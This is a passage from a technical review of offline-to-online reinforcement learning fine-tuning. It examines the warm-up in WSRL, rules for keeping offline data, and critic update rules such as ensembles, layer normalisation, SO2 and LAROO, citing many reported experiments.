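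Zhou and colleagues' own method, WSRL, provides a cleaner test because it has no penalty. Loading the whole offline dataset into its buffer did not help on average and slightly slowed later learning. The data themselves therefore appear to do only modest harm, at least for an agent that starts from a good policy.

In some tasks, retained data are also a poor substitute for a pretrained policy. Zhou and colleagues trained a real robot arm to insert a block with pegs into matching holes, using about 17,000 recorded transitions. The pretrained Cal-QL policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and after 18 minutes of training with WSRL it succeeded in all 20. SERL, which had the same data in its buffer but no pretrained policy, succeeded in none after 50 minutes.

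Li and colleagues found that WSRL clearly beat RLPD on a large AntMaze but lost to it by a wide margin on Adroit's ball-relocation task.

### Comparing the policy with the dataset

*The Three Regimes* offers a rule for predicting such results. Li and colleagues compare the pretrained policy's return $J(\pi_0)$ with the average return of the dataset's trajectories, $J(\pi_{\mathcal D})$, and recommend preserving whichever source is better. If $J^*_{\text{off}}$ is the higher of the two returns, the best score during fine-tuning is

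$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = \underbrace{J^*_{\text{off}}}_{\text{prior}} + \underbrace{\min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*_{\text{off}}}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{\max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n)}_{\text{plasticity}}$$

Suppose the policy starts at 0.6, the dataset averages 0.4, and the score falls to 0.2 before reaching 0.9. The prior is 0.6, stability is −0.4 and plasticity is 0.7. Experiments can test the prediction about which source to preserve, but not the equation itself, which holds for any run by simple algebra.

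Li and colleagues did so in the same 63 settings in which they measured the performance drop. They used statistical tests with a margin of 0.05 (an expert scores about 1) to decide whether the policy was better than the dataset, worse, or about equal. They then fine-tuned with two kinds of method:

- Policy-centred methods train only on online data, and add either a rollout warm-up or the regularisation from pretraining.
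- Dataset-centred methods use 50% offline data, with or without first resetting the networks to random weights.

In each setting, they compared the better method of each kind, usually by its scores in the last 50,000 steps:

| Result of fine-tuning | Policy better at the start (32) | About equal (8) | Dataset better at the start (23) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy-centred method wins | 24 | 2 | 1 |
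| No significant difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Dataset-centred method wins | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings and predicted the opposite of the result in only three. In the other 15, either the rule predicted a tie and one side won, or it predicted a winner and the two sides tied. Always choosing the policy-centred method would have been right in 27 settings.

The rule is least accurate when the two sources are about equal. It was right in only two of these eight settings, although the gap was below 0.1 in six of them. Widening the margin to 0.1 puts 23 settings in this group and lowers the number of correct predictions to 37. With no margin, 46 predictions are correct.

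The average improvements show how much a wrong choice costs. They measure the best score during fine-tuning against the better of the two starting returns:

| Fine-tuning method | Policy better | About equal | Dataset better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout warm-up, no offline data | 0.471 | 0.501 | −0.182 |
| 50% offline data | 0.421 | 0.638 | 0.023 |
| 50% offline data after a reset | 0.396 | 0.516 | 0.101 |
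| 50% offline data with the offline regularisation | 0.270 | 0.646 | −0.174 |

Using offline data instead of a warm-up lowered performance by only 0.05 where the policy was better than the dataset, and raised it by about 0.2 where the dataset was better. Keeping the offline data is therefore the safer choice when one can't tell which is better, although results varied widely between settings. Where the policy was better, adding the offline regularisation lowered performance much more than using the data did, which fits the evidence that Cal-QL's penalty causes much of its slowness.

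In 13 of the 23 settings where the dataset was better, resetting the networks before training on the mixed data outperformed keeping the pretrained weights. In those cases, the pretrained weights were a worse starting point than random ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, saying the networks had become harder to train and contained little useful knowledge. The benefit took time to appear, and after 50,000 steps agents with and without a reset still performed about equally on average.

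### What happens to the values

Li and colleagues also tracked the critics of Cal-QL agents that had a warm-up but no offline data. In a representative case where the dataset was better than the policy, the TD loss on offline data exceeded 1,000 during the first 100,000 steps and the Q-values on those data diverged. Where the policy was better, the loss peaked near 100 and the Q-values did not diverge. Critics trained on 50% offline data stayed stable in both cases.

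The loss is a squared error, so a tenfold difference in loss means errors about three times as large. The two cases also come from different datasets, whose returns may have different scales. The divergence of the Q-values is therefore stronger evidence than the gap between the losses. It suggests that a good policy doesn't need a critic that is accurate on the old data, because it collects useful experience itself, but a poor policy can't replace the successes it no longer trains on.

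The pretrained critic did not reliably predict whether keeping the dataset would help. In place of the comparison of returns, Li and colleagues tried comparing the critic's average value on the dataset with the returns recorded there. This predicted the result correctly in only 32 settings and predicted the opposite in 19. It rated the policy as better than the dataset in 46 settings, while the policy was better by actual returns in 32.

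### What the average return leaves out

The rule's success partly reflects differences between the benchmarks. Of the 23 settings where the dataset was better, 17 come from Adroit and Kitchen, where rewards are sparse and pretraining often fails. The three Adroit datasets in the study contain only successful trajectories, so they average 1.0, while no pretrained policy scored above 0.02 on ball relocation. By Li and colleagues' counts, a cruder rule of keeping the dataset if rewards are sparse and following the policy otherwise would have been right in 40 of the 63 settings. But it would have predicted the opposite of the result in 12, while comparing returns did so in three.

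An average also doesn't show how returns vary within a dataset. HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset averages 0.64 because half of it comes from a mediocre policy and half from an expert. The rule would give the same result for a dataset in which every run scored 0.64, even though that dataset would contain no expert behaviour to learn from.

A policy that always fails may still get close to the goal. Li and colleagues tried to account for this by measuring progress, such as the distance to the goal in AntMaze. Using progress gave the right answer in 16 of the 27 settings with sparse rewards, compared with 21 for the ordinary return. Their measure was crude, though, because straight-line distance ignores the maze's walls.

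Coverage is probably the most important omission, and Li and colleagues leave it to future work. The large AntMaze datasets have an average return of only about 0.1 despite their broad coverage. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned HalfCheetah agents for a million steps. Agents pretrained on random movements, whose average return is close to zero, reached about 15,000, while those pretrained on medium data reached only 12,000. Lee and colleagues suggest that the more varied data helped the critic to extrapolate and the agent to explore. However, the medium-replay dataset is also varied and gave the worst final result, possibly because it is much smaller.

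## Why does a short warm-up with the old policy stabilise recalibration?

Without its offline data, an agent has little to keep the critic's values stable during the first few thousand updates. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou and colleagues propose Warm-Start RL (WSRL), which replaces the dataset with 5,000 steps of new experience, half a percent of a typical million-step D4RL dataset. The pretrained policy collects these steps before online training begins.

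### The algorithm

WSRL works as follows:

1. Pretrain a policy and a critic on the dataset with any offline method. Zhou and colleagues mostly use Cal-QL.
2. Load both networks, together with the state of their optimisers, and start with an empty replay buffer. The offline dataset plays no further part.
3. Act with the frozen pretrained policy for $K = 5{,}000$ steps and store the transitions. Neither network trains during this phase.
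4. From then on, act with the current policy and add each transition to the same buffer. After every step, draw four batches of 256 transitions, update the critic once on each batch, and update the actor once on all four together.

Zhou and colleagues use SAC updates with no conservative penalty, because a pessimistic method such as Cal-QL learned more slowly at this stage. They train ten critics with layer normalisation and use the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each target. On AntMaze they use the highest target across the ensemble instead, and suggest that these tasks need more optimism.

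The warm-up transitions stay in the buffer, but their share of it shrinks. After $n$ online steps the share is $K/n$, which is half at 10,000 steps, a tenth at 50,000 and 1% at 500,000. The warm-up data therefore act like a small offline dataset whose share of the buffer falls without a schedule.

On seven AntMaze, Kitchen and Adroit tasks, WSRL learned faster and reached higher final performance than CQL, IQL and Cal-QL agents that did not keep the offline data. It usually also beat versions of these methods that did. When Zhou and colleagues gave the other methods ten critics and layer normalisation as well, the gap narrowed on AntMaze, but WSRL stayed ahead.

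The closest competitor to WSRL was jump-start RL (JSRL), in which the frozen policy acts for the first part of some episodes before the current policy takes over. Zhou and colleagues strengthened JSRL by starting the current policy from the pretrained one. This version matched WSRL on Adroit but did much worse on AntMaze and Kitchen. They suspect it did worse because JSRL discards the pretrained critic.

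### Why the rollouts help

Offline pretraining gives the lowest values to unfamiliar state-action pairs, and targets computed from those pairs start the downward spiral. Zhou and colleagues argue that the pretrained policy's rollouts lie closer to the offline data, where the values are less pessimistic. The rollouts also come from the distribution the agent encounters when it starts learning online. The critic can therefore adjust to the new data without relying on its most pessimistic estimates, and frequent updates speed up this adjustment.

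This explanation is incomplete, because an agent without a warm-up also collects its first transitions with the pretrained policy. The warm-up changes how much data the agent has when updates start. In the algorithm as written, an agent with $K = 0$ starts training after its first step, on batches that repeat a single transition. Its policy starts to change based on a few transitions from one episode, and the changed policy then collects the next data. After a warm-up, the first batch draws on many episodes. A Kitchen episode lasts at most 280 steps in the main comparisons, so a 5,000-step warm-up contains at least 17 complete episodes.

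The simple error model for the downward spiral suggests another benefit. In that model, errors build up only while a gap $d$ keeps reopening between the pairs just updated and the next actions used in their targets. Right after a warm-up, the policy that filled the buffer also chooses the next action in each target, so the targets use the kind of pairs that the critic is training on. The gap should therefore be small, and old errors should shrink. The gap can grow again once the actor changes, but by then the critic has had time to correct some of its errors.

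Measurements on a large AntMaze fit this account. With a warm-up, the Q-values did not become overly pessimistic, and the TD error on the offline data stayed small even though the agent no longer trained on those data. Without a warm-up, the Q-values and the TD error both diverged.

### Tests that isolate the cause

Zhou and colleagues varied what the buffer contained when training began:

| Buffer at the start of training | Tasks | Result |
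| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | Three environments | Worse performance or much higher variance |
| Random actions | kitchen-mixed, kitchen-partial | Hardly better than an empty buffer |
| 5,000 transitions from the offline dataset | Adroit, Kitchen, AntMaze | Similar to WSRL on Adroit, slightly worse on Kitchen, much worse on AntMaze |
| 1,000 steps of the pretrained policy | kitchen-mixed, a large AntMaze, Adroit door | Sometimes unstable or a lower final score |
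| 20,000 steps of the pretrained policy | Same three tasks | Slower improvement on kitchen-mixed |

The amount of data in the buffer can't be the main reason for WSRL's success, since data collected with random actions barely helped. This was worth testing because deep reinforcement learning agents can overfit to their first few transitions, and any data in the buffer might prevent that.

Comparing warm-up on offline transitions with warm-up on the pretrained policy's own rollouts helps separate the effect of closeness to the old data from that of relevance to the new task. If avoiding pessimistic values were enough, offline transitions should be the safest data, because the critic trained on exactly that distribution. But AntMaze's dataset covers nearly the whole maze, so most of a random sample lies off the route the agent will take. Adroit's data come from a few demonstrations and a policy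 that imitates them, so a random sample probably resembles the pretrained policy's rollouts. That would explain why the two kinds of warm-up performed alike there.

The best length is less certain. Some of the Kitchen experiments use episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so the shortest warm-up may contain only one episode. Data from the longest warm-up still makes up half the buffer at step 40,000, and Zhou and colleagues think that this much old behaviour slows improvement. They tried no other lengths and used 5,000 steps for every task, though episode lengths vary widely between tasks. That is a workable default, but someone with a new task might do better to set the length in episodes.

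### Does calibration during pretraining still matter?

WSRL learned about equally well on Kitchen whether its initial critic came from CQL, IQL or Cal-QL, so the agent can evidently correct badly scaled Q-values online, at least on these tasks. Someone who plans to use a warm-up and frequent SAC updates can therefore choose an offline method for the quality of its policy and worry less about whether its values are calibrated.

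Kitchen is a weak test of this, though. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared the pretrained critic with a randomly initialised one. The pretrained critic sped up learning on AntMaze in particular, but did not help in some other domains. They attribute this to AntMaze's broad data, which produce a better critic than the narrower Kitchen and Adroit datasets. If the starting critic matters little on Kitchen, three different critics could perform alike there even without a warm-up. A harder test would use the narrow AntMaze dataset on which Nakamoto and colleagues found CQL's values much too low.

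### The dip remains

WSRL's performance still drops when the updates begin, and keeping the policy frozen for longer while the critic trains only postpones the drop. However, WSRL recovered much faster than CQL and Cal-QL did.

The way WSRL's policy diverged from its pretrained version helps explain why the warm-up stabilises recalibration. The policy changed little in the states the agent visited online. In the offline dataset's states, it moved about as far as the other two policies eventually did, but sooner. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as rapid specialisation, in which the agent drops behaviour the task doesn't need and keeps what it uses.

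The critics of CQL and Cal-QL also usually moved far from their pretrained versions, as measured by softmax KL divergence, while WSRL's stayed close in both online and offline states. WSRL's critics therefore still rated actions similarly relative to one another after the switch to online training, even if their values rose or fell together. But WSRL also differs from the other two methods in its update rule, number of critics and update frequency, so this stability can't all be attributed to the warm-up.

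Warm-ups helped less in experiments outside the WSRL study. A rollout warm-up barely reduced the average early drop in performance in Li and colleagues' runs, and de Lara and Shkurti's Cal-QL and IQL agents still lost performance on most tasks even with one. These results are consistent with the finding that WSRL does better with a warm-up than without one, but they suggest that its smooth recovery also depends on the rest of the method.

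### Tests on real robots

Zhou and colleagues added the peg-insertion experiment after the version published at ICLR 2025. In 18 minutes, WSRL raised a robot arm's successes from 13 to 20 out of 20 trials, while SERL had none after 50 minutes. Under SERL, the arm often drifted to unfamiliar positions and stopped there. WSRL's warm-up took 11 of the 18 minutes, leaving only seven for learning, about 3,000 steps. The arm relied on two wrist cameras, and a trained classifier supplied the reward for success.

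The robot experiment covers one task with few trials. The 95% confidence interval for 20 successes in 20 trials extends down to a success rate of 83%. The comparison also disadvantages SERL. Zhou and colleagues found elsewhere that SERL needs more than an hour to learn this task without human intervention, so fifty minutes may have been too short. They also didn't test WSRL without a warm-up on the robot, so the experiment supports the whole method but doesn't show how much the first 5,000 steps contributed.

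*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) compares training with and without a warm-up. SAC agents pretrained in simulators continued training on hardware, with three seeds per experiment. A warm-up made learning more stable on a four-legged Unitree Go1 and on a small race car that had to park quickly. A Franka arm that had to lift a cube learned well without one. The warm-ups lasted 5,000 steps on the Go1 and the arm, and 1,250 on the car.

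These agents had no conservative pretraining, so a warm-up can help for reasons other than avoiding pessimistic values. Their switch also differs from the usual one because a simulator never matches the real world exactly, so the change in dynamics alters the true Q-function as well as the data. In a simulated version of the race car, ordinary SAC developed widespread overestimates as its performance fell, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe underestimates.

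Even with a warm-up, training on all three robots remained highly unstable when the actor updated after every critic step at the critic's learning rate. It became stable when As and colleagues updated the actor once per 20 critic steps and lowered its learning rate. They explain this with a bound on how far the critic's error can distort one actor update:

$$\|\theta_{\text{actual}} - \theta_{\text{ideal}}\| \le \beta_\pi\,\|C\|\,q^M\,\|e\|$$

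Here $\theta_{\text{ideal}}$ is the actor after an update with a fully adjusted critic, and $e$ is the distance between the critic's current weights and the weights it would settle at on the current data. $M$ is the number of critic updates per actor update, $q$ is the share of the error that remains after each critic update, $\beta_\pi$ is the actor's learning rate, and $C$ measures the actor's sensitivity to the critic. If $q$ is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error, the four used by WSRL leave 66%, and 20 leave 12%. The bound applies when errors are small and the critic moves steadily towards its targets. In that case, it shows why the ratio of critic to actor updates can matter even once the buffer holds suitable data.

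A warm-up can also include training. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Before online fine-tuning, it adds a small batch of the pretrained policy's rollouts to the offline data, then trains the critic with Cal-QL's loss and the actor on the mixture. On four simulated tasks, agents without this stage lost performance immediately and needed 20,000 steps on average to reach 80% success, compared with 13,500 for the full method. This stage is a stronger intervention than WSRL's warm-up because it also trains the actor and keeps the offline data.

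### What the rollouts can't teach the critic

The policy that collects the warm-up data limits how informative that data can be. On Adroit's ball-relocation task, CQL, IQL and Cal-QL all produced policies with a success rate near zero, and WSRL learned nothing when it started from the Cal-QL policy. On one version of kitchen-complete, where Cal-QL started at 15%, WSRL improved somewhat but still performed poorly. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* describes this dependence on the quality of the offline data as a key limitation of WSRL. Rollouts that never reach the goal contain no successes that could help correct the critic, and Zhou and colleagues add that a badly pretrained network may be harder to train than a fresh one.

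Even a good policy tends to take similar actions whenever it reaches a given state, so its rollouts include few of the alternatives. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* compares critics trained on rollouts from one policy and from three policies that had learned from the same data. The single-policy critic gave nearly the same value to every action in a state, which gave the actor little guidance about which alternative to try. The study then pooled warm-up rollouts from several policies while holding the number of trajectories fixed. Fine-tuning generally improved as the number of policies grew, with the best results from five additional policies. Training the extra policies takes more computation, but it addresses a weakness that a longer warm-up with one policy would not.

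Language-model training has a similar step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a language model on responses it has just generated, using a state-value model that estimates how likely each unfinished response is to succeed. Developers often initialise this value model from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and rates early fragments too low. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the resulting rise in values over a response makes early words look too beneficial, so the language model learns to give short answers and loses its long chains of reasoning. They froze the language model, generated responses and fitted the value model to the final rewards before PPO began. This raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 5.6% to 29.4%, and *VAPO* (2025) uses the same step. As with WSRL, the length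 of the warm-up mattered, and 100 steps of value training worked better than 50 or 150. But the initial error here comes from a network trained for a different purpose, not from a shift between offline and online data. The value model also rates states, not actions, and trains during the warm-up on observed outcomes without bootstrapping, whereas WSRL only collects data at that stage. Fitting a fixed policy has limits here too. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) held a language model fixed and trained standard value models on its responses, but these models predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in a response with only about 51% accuracy.

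## Which update rules keep the Q-function stable while it adjusts?

WSRL's warm-up determines what data the critic trains on when online updates begin. WSRL also relies on a large critic ensemble, layer normalisation, frequent critic updates and a loss without the conservative penalty. Each of these choices affects the value errors, and some push the values in opposite directions.

### Combining several critics

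Suppose the next state-action pair in a target has a true value of 10, and four critics estimate it at 7, 9, 11 and 13. If the algorithm draws two critics at random and uses the lower estimate, the six possible pairs give 7 three times, 9 twice and 11 once. With a reward of zero and $\gamma = 0.99$, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Average value used | Average target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random critic | 10 | 9.90 |
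| Lower of two random critics | 8.33 | 8.25 |
| Lowest of all four | 7 | 6.93 |
| Highest of all four | 13 | 12.87 |

If all four estimates were close to 10, the rules would give nearly the same target. Taking the minimum therefore lowers values mainly where the critics disagree, which tends to be where data are scarce. Ball and colleagues point out that taking the minimum of two critics sets the target one standard deviation below their average, which can be too cautious.

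Taking the lower of two critics' estimates as a precaution can hurt the agent in AntMaze. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, the agent receives −5 per step and 5 at the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the goal in 200 steps is worth −432.3 and reaching it in 201 steps is worth −433.0, so a wasted step lowers the return by only 0.7. If the critics agree about the slower action but their estimates of the faster one have a standard deviation of 1.2, taking the lower estimate cancels the faster action's advantage on average.

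Zhou and colleagues take the highest of all ten targets on AntMaze and report that this choice made no difference in other environments. Their explanation, that AntMaze needs more optimism, is a guess. The highest of ten equally uncertain estimates is about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. That overestimate would be dangerous offline, but an online agent can try an overrated action and correct its value. Zhou and colleagues list RLPD and JSRL as using one randomly chosen critic on AntMaze, so part of WSRL's lead there may come from its target rule.

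Lee and colleagues use an ensemble to make CQL's pessimism more reliable. They pretrain five CQL agents separately and average their critics. A single critic may overvalue some unfamiliar actions, and averaging reduces these errors. They also merge the five actors into one normal distribution with the mean and variance of the mixture, so the merged actor explores more when the actors disagree. For example, two actors that choose 0.2 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, merge into one with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The merged agent then trains with SAC's loss.

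To test this, Lee and colleagues checked whether the critic assigned higher values to actions taken during fine-tuning than to random actions in the same states. The averaged critic separated the two groups better than a single critic. But random actions are usually worse as well as less familiar, so this result could reflect either useful pessimism or ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning on walker2d-random also improved as the ensemble grew from one agent to two and then five.

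### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation limits how extreme the values can become far from the data. For a layer with $d$ units and outputs $h_i$, it computes

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - m}{\sigma_h}$$

where $m$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation across the units. The outputs (3, 1, −1, −3) and outputs a hundred times larger both become (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). Without this step, the critic's output can keep growing as its input moves away from the data.

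The squares of the $z_i$ add up to $d$, so the vector $z$ has length $\sqrt{d}$. The critic's value is a weighted sum of these signals after a ReLU, which sets negative signals to zero. Leaving aside the layer's learned scale and offset,

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(z)| \le \|w\|\,\|\mathrm{relu}(z)\| \le \|w\|\,\|z\| = \sqrt{d}\,\|w\|$$

Ball and colleagues give the bound as $\|w\|$, which omits the factor $\sqrt{d}$ (16 for a layer of 256 units). Their argument still works because the bound applies to every state and action, including those outside any dataset. They also fitted small networks to points in a circle, with the distance from the centre as the label. Outside the circle, the plain network's predictions grew without limit, while the normalised network's stayed bounded.

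The limit is loose, and it rises if training increases the weights $w$. It can stop values from suddenly exploding, but it can't prevent the moderate underestimates of the downward spiral. This may be why layer normalisation alone hardly changed the results of CQL, IQL and Cal-QL when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned them without offline data. Combining it with ten critics helped considerably on AntMaze but not much elsewhere.

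### More updates per step

A higher update-to-data (UTD) ratio speeds up corrections because bootstrapping needs many gradient steps to carry a new value back to earlier states. If the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update, closing 63% of the gap between them takes 200 updates, or 200 environment steps at a ratio of 1, 50 at WSRL's ratio of 4, and 10 at a ratio of 20.

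A higher update-to-data ratio also spreads errors faster. In the simple model of the downward spiral, the error depends on the number of rounds of updates, so more rounds let the values fall further before the agent collects new data. Many updates on a few transitions can also fit the noise in those transitions. Nakamoto and colleagues saw this overfitting with Cal-QL at a ratio of 20. After they added layer normalisation and an ensemble, the ratio of 20 performed better than a ratio of 1.

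Extra updates don't help every method. On the camera-based pick-and-place task, Nakamoto and colleagues found that five updates per step improved CQL but did not improve IQL's final performance. More aggressive policy updates often made IQL unlearn its offline policy. They conclude that IQL's constraint on the policy was slowing it down, and that faster updates could not fix this safely. The benefit also shrinks as the number of updates per step rises. Zhou and colleagues found that both WSRL and RLPD did only slightly better with 20 updates per step than with four.

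### Dropping the conservative penalty

Two experiments seem to disagree about whether an agent should switch to SAC after conservative pretraining. In Nakamoto and colleagues' benchmark, SAC did worse than CQL after CQL pretraining, but the average scores before and after fine-tuning varied widely between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | CQL throughout | CQL, then SAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large AntMaze (2) | 29.5 → 81.5 | 28.5 → 0 |
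| Medium AntMaze (2) | 63.5 → 98.0 | 65.5 → 98.0 |
| Kitchen (3) | 46.7 → 53.0 | 50.3 → 2.3 |
| Adroit (3) | 27.7 → 56.7 | 26.0 → 25.3 |
| Pick-and-place (1) | 50 → 97 | 42 → 41 |
| All (11) | 42 → 71 | 42 → 29 |

Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that SAC learned much faster than Cal-QL when both started from the same pretrained networks and had the same warm-up. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

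| | Nakamoto and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | CQL | Cal-QL |
| Offline data in each batch | 25% on Kitchen, 50% elsewhere | None |
| Rollout warm-up | No | 5,000 steps |
| Large ensemble and layer normalisation | No | Yes |
| Critic updates per step | Usually 1 | 4 |

Calibrated pretraining is unlikely to explain the contrast on Kitchen, because WSRL worked about as well there when it started from a CQL critic. Retaining offline data might do harm, because SAC without a penalty can overvalue actions in stored states that the agent never revisits. But WSRL did not collapse when Zhou and colleagues loaded the offline dataset into its buffer, so retention can't be the whole explanation. WSRL does worse without its warm-up, but de Lara and Shkurti's SAC agents also had a warm-up and still lost performance on most tasks.

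The other stabilisers probably account for much of the difference. Nakamoto and colleagues also trained SAC from scratch with the offline data in its buffer, and it scored 0 on both large AntMaze tasks. RLPD adds layer normalisation, an ensemble, frequent updates and half-and-half batches to this approach, and learns D4RL's mazes well. Half-and-half batches alone are not enough, because Nakamoto and colleagues' version of Hybrid RL used them and still scored 0 on the large mazes.

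The way the targets were computed may also have hurt the CQL-then-SAC agents. Nakamoto and colleagues' CQL samples ten next actions (four on pick-and-place) and uses the highest Q-value among them in the target. They gave the SAC agents CQL's other settings. If those included this rule, the SAC targets were biased upward with no penalty to offset the bias. Nobody has varied all these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

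Other results suggest that removing the penalty alone is not enough. On 12 locomotion datasets, Zhang and colleagues removed the offline constraints from CQL, TD3+BC and EDAC agents during fine-tuning. CQL and EDAC still improved slowly, and TD3+BC ended below its starting score. Lee and colleagues found that dropping CQL's penalty sometimes caused early instability on narrow datasets, but keeping it stopped progress on HalfCheetah. On their camera-based manipulation tasks, their full method worked well with or without the penalty.

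Starting with a pessimistic critic does not seem to limit later performance. In Lee and colleagues' million-step HalfCheetah runs, agents that started with pessimistic critics finished about level with those that started with neutral ones, and ahead on the random dataset. A compromise is to weaken the penalty when online training starts. Nakamoto and colleagues cut its weight from 5 to 0.5 for CQL and Cal-QL on pick-and-place, and the methods reached 97 and 99, respectively.

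### Smoothing the targets

SO2, which Zhang and colleagues published at AAAI 2024, changes two parts of the update for SAC with a critic ensemble. It adds random noise to the next action in each target, and it updates the critics and actor ten times per environment step. The noise $\epsilon$ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, clipped at ±0.6:

$$y = r + \gamma\big(Q_{\bar\theta}(s', a' + \epsilon) - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big)$$

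The noise averages the critic's values over nearby actions, which flattens narrow peaks. Suppose the critic assigns 10 to every action except those in a band 0.1 wide around the policy's choice, where it wrongly assigns 50. Without noise, the target uses 50. With noise, the action stays in the band only 13% of the time, so the average value is $10 + 0.13 \times 40 \approx 15$. The frequent updates then spread the corrected values. However, smoothing would also flatten a real peak in a task that requires precise movements.

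Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to test whether SO2 improves the critic's ranking of state-action pairs. With both of its changes, SO2 ranked them better than the EDAC baseline on all three locomotion robots. This test doesn't measure whether the values have the right scale.

Across 12 locomotion datasets, SO2's average score rose from 76.1 to 98.9 in 100,000 online steps, while the average for Lee and colleagues' method rose from 48.4 to 75.9. SO2 gained fewer points (22.8 against 27.5), so much of its final lead comes from its better starting policies. Adding SO2's two changes to Lee and colleagues' method is a fairer test of the update rule, and it raised that method's final average from 75.9 to 88.6.

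The results on Walker2d show how sensitive SO2 is to its settings:

| Setting | Random dataset | Average of the other three datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default (noise 0.3, ten updates) | 62.9 | 106.2 |
| Noise 0.15 | 24.6 | 99.5 |
| Noise 0.45 | 22.9 | 102.4 |
| Five updates per step | 30.8 | 102.4 |
| One update per step | 29.5 | 98.5 |

On the random dataset, every change to the settings cut the score by roughly half or more. The settings mattered much less on the other datasets. The table has no result without noise, so it shows how much the noise level matters but not how much SO2 gains from using noise at all.

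### Limiting the pull of large errors

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Q-Value Bias in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, published at ICLR 2026, look at the whole distribution of value errors as well as the average. They subtracted observed returns from the critic's predictions on online data. The comparison included PEX, which keeps the offline policy and trains a second one beside it, and ENOTO, which relies on a critic ensemble. After 100,000 steps on walker2d-medium, they found:

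| Method | Mean error | Standard deviation | Kurtosis | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cal-QL | 55.1 | 109 | 8.5 | 83.7 |
| PEX | 78.8 | 146 | 8.5 | 42.5 |
| SO2 | 22.0 | 126 | 9.0 | 100.6 |
| ENOTO | 6.1 | 123 | 9.0 | 110.2 |

Kurtosis measures how much extreme values contribute to the spread, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. All four methods therefore have heavy-tailed errors, with some very large overestimates. ENOTO's mean error is close to zero, but its individual errors are still large. The scores follow the mean error more closely than the kurtosis, which hardly varies between methods. Four methods provide only weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that heavy tails are the main reason the methods perform differently.

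The errors tended to grow with distance from the offline data. The rank correlation on hopper-medium-expert was 0.54 or 0.44, depending on how Guo and colleagues measured distance. It was weaker on Walker2d. Distribution shift is therefore probably one cause of the tails. Another is that bootstrapping favours actions with overestimated values.

With the usual squared loss, a TD error of 100 pulls on the critic a hundred times as hard as an error of 1, so a few extreme errors can dominate a batch. Guo and colleagues' method, LAROO, models value errors with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. Comparing the distributions implied by the critic's value and by its target leads to the loss

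$$D_b(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{|x|}{b}\Big) + \frac{|x|}{b} - 1$$

where $x$ is the TD error and $b$ is the scale of the Laplace distribution. For small errors, the loss behaves like a squared loss. For large ones, its slope levels off at $1/b$. With $b = 10$, an error of 100 pulls only about 10.5 times as hard as an error of 1. LAROO also takes the minimum over a random subset of critics in each target, which brings the average error closer to zero.

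LAROO sets $b$ from the spread of TD errors in each batch, because the true value errors are unknown during training. This assumes that the errors in a value and its target are independent, but bootstrapping can give both a shared error that doesn't show up in the TD error. Guo and colleagues found that the estimated scale still closely tracked the scale of the true errors. The loss could also slow useful corrections, since a large TD error may come from the first success in a sparse-reward task.

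Guo and colleagues prove that, for $b > 1$, one update with this loss passes on less of the target's bias than one with a squared loss. But this loss also has a smaller slope, so the update makes a smaller correction. Lowering the learning rate would also reduce the bias passed on in one step. The theorem doesn't show that LAROO gets closer to the true values.

The experiments are more persuasive. Over 15 locomotion datasets with five seeds each, LAROO's average score rose from 68.2 to 105.2 in 100,000 steps. BOORL, a Bayesian method that started from the same offline agents, reached 91.9. Guo and colleagues report a 54.8% advantage over BOORL, but this compares total improvement during fine-tuning, and the final scores differ by about 14%. The new loss also improved TD3, Cal-QL and ENOTO on Walker2d when it replaced their squared loss, which suggests that it helps even without the rest of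 LAROO.

LAROO's advantage over SO2 is less certain. On the 12 datasets in both studies, LAROO averaged 103.1 and SO2 averaged 84.5 in Guo and colleagues' rerun. Zhang and colleagues had reported 98.9 for SO2 on the same datasets after the same number of steps, which would reduce LAROO's lead from 19 points to four.

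## Is it better to discard the offline Q-function and learn a new one?

These update rules all start from the pretrained critic. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead keep the pretrained policy and train a new critic. A new critic doesn't inherit the pretrained critic's errors, but it also starts without anything learned from the dataset.

### A pretrained critic against a random one

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison. They trained a policy by imitation, then fine-tuned it once with a critic pretrained on the same data and once with a randomly initialised critic. They used three tasks from Robomimic and three from OGBench, each with between 10 and 100 demonstrations.

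The fine-tuning algorithm, EXPO, samples actions from the pretrained policy, adds a small learned correction to each, and chooses the action with the highest value from the original and corrected ones. Dong and colleagues used ten critics with layer normalisation and drew half of each batch from the offline data.

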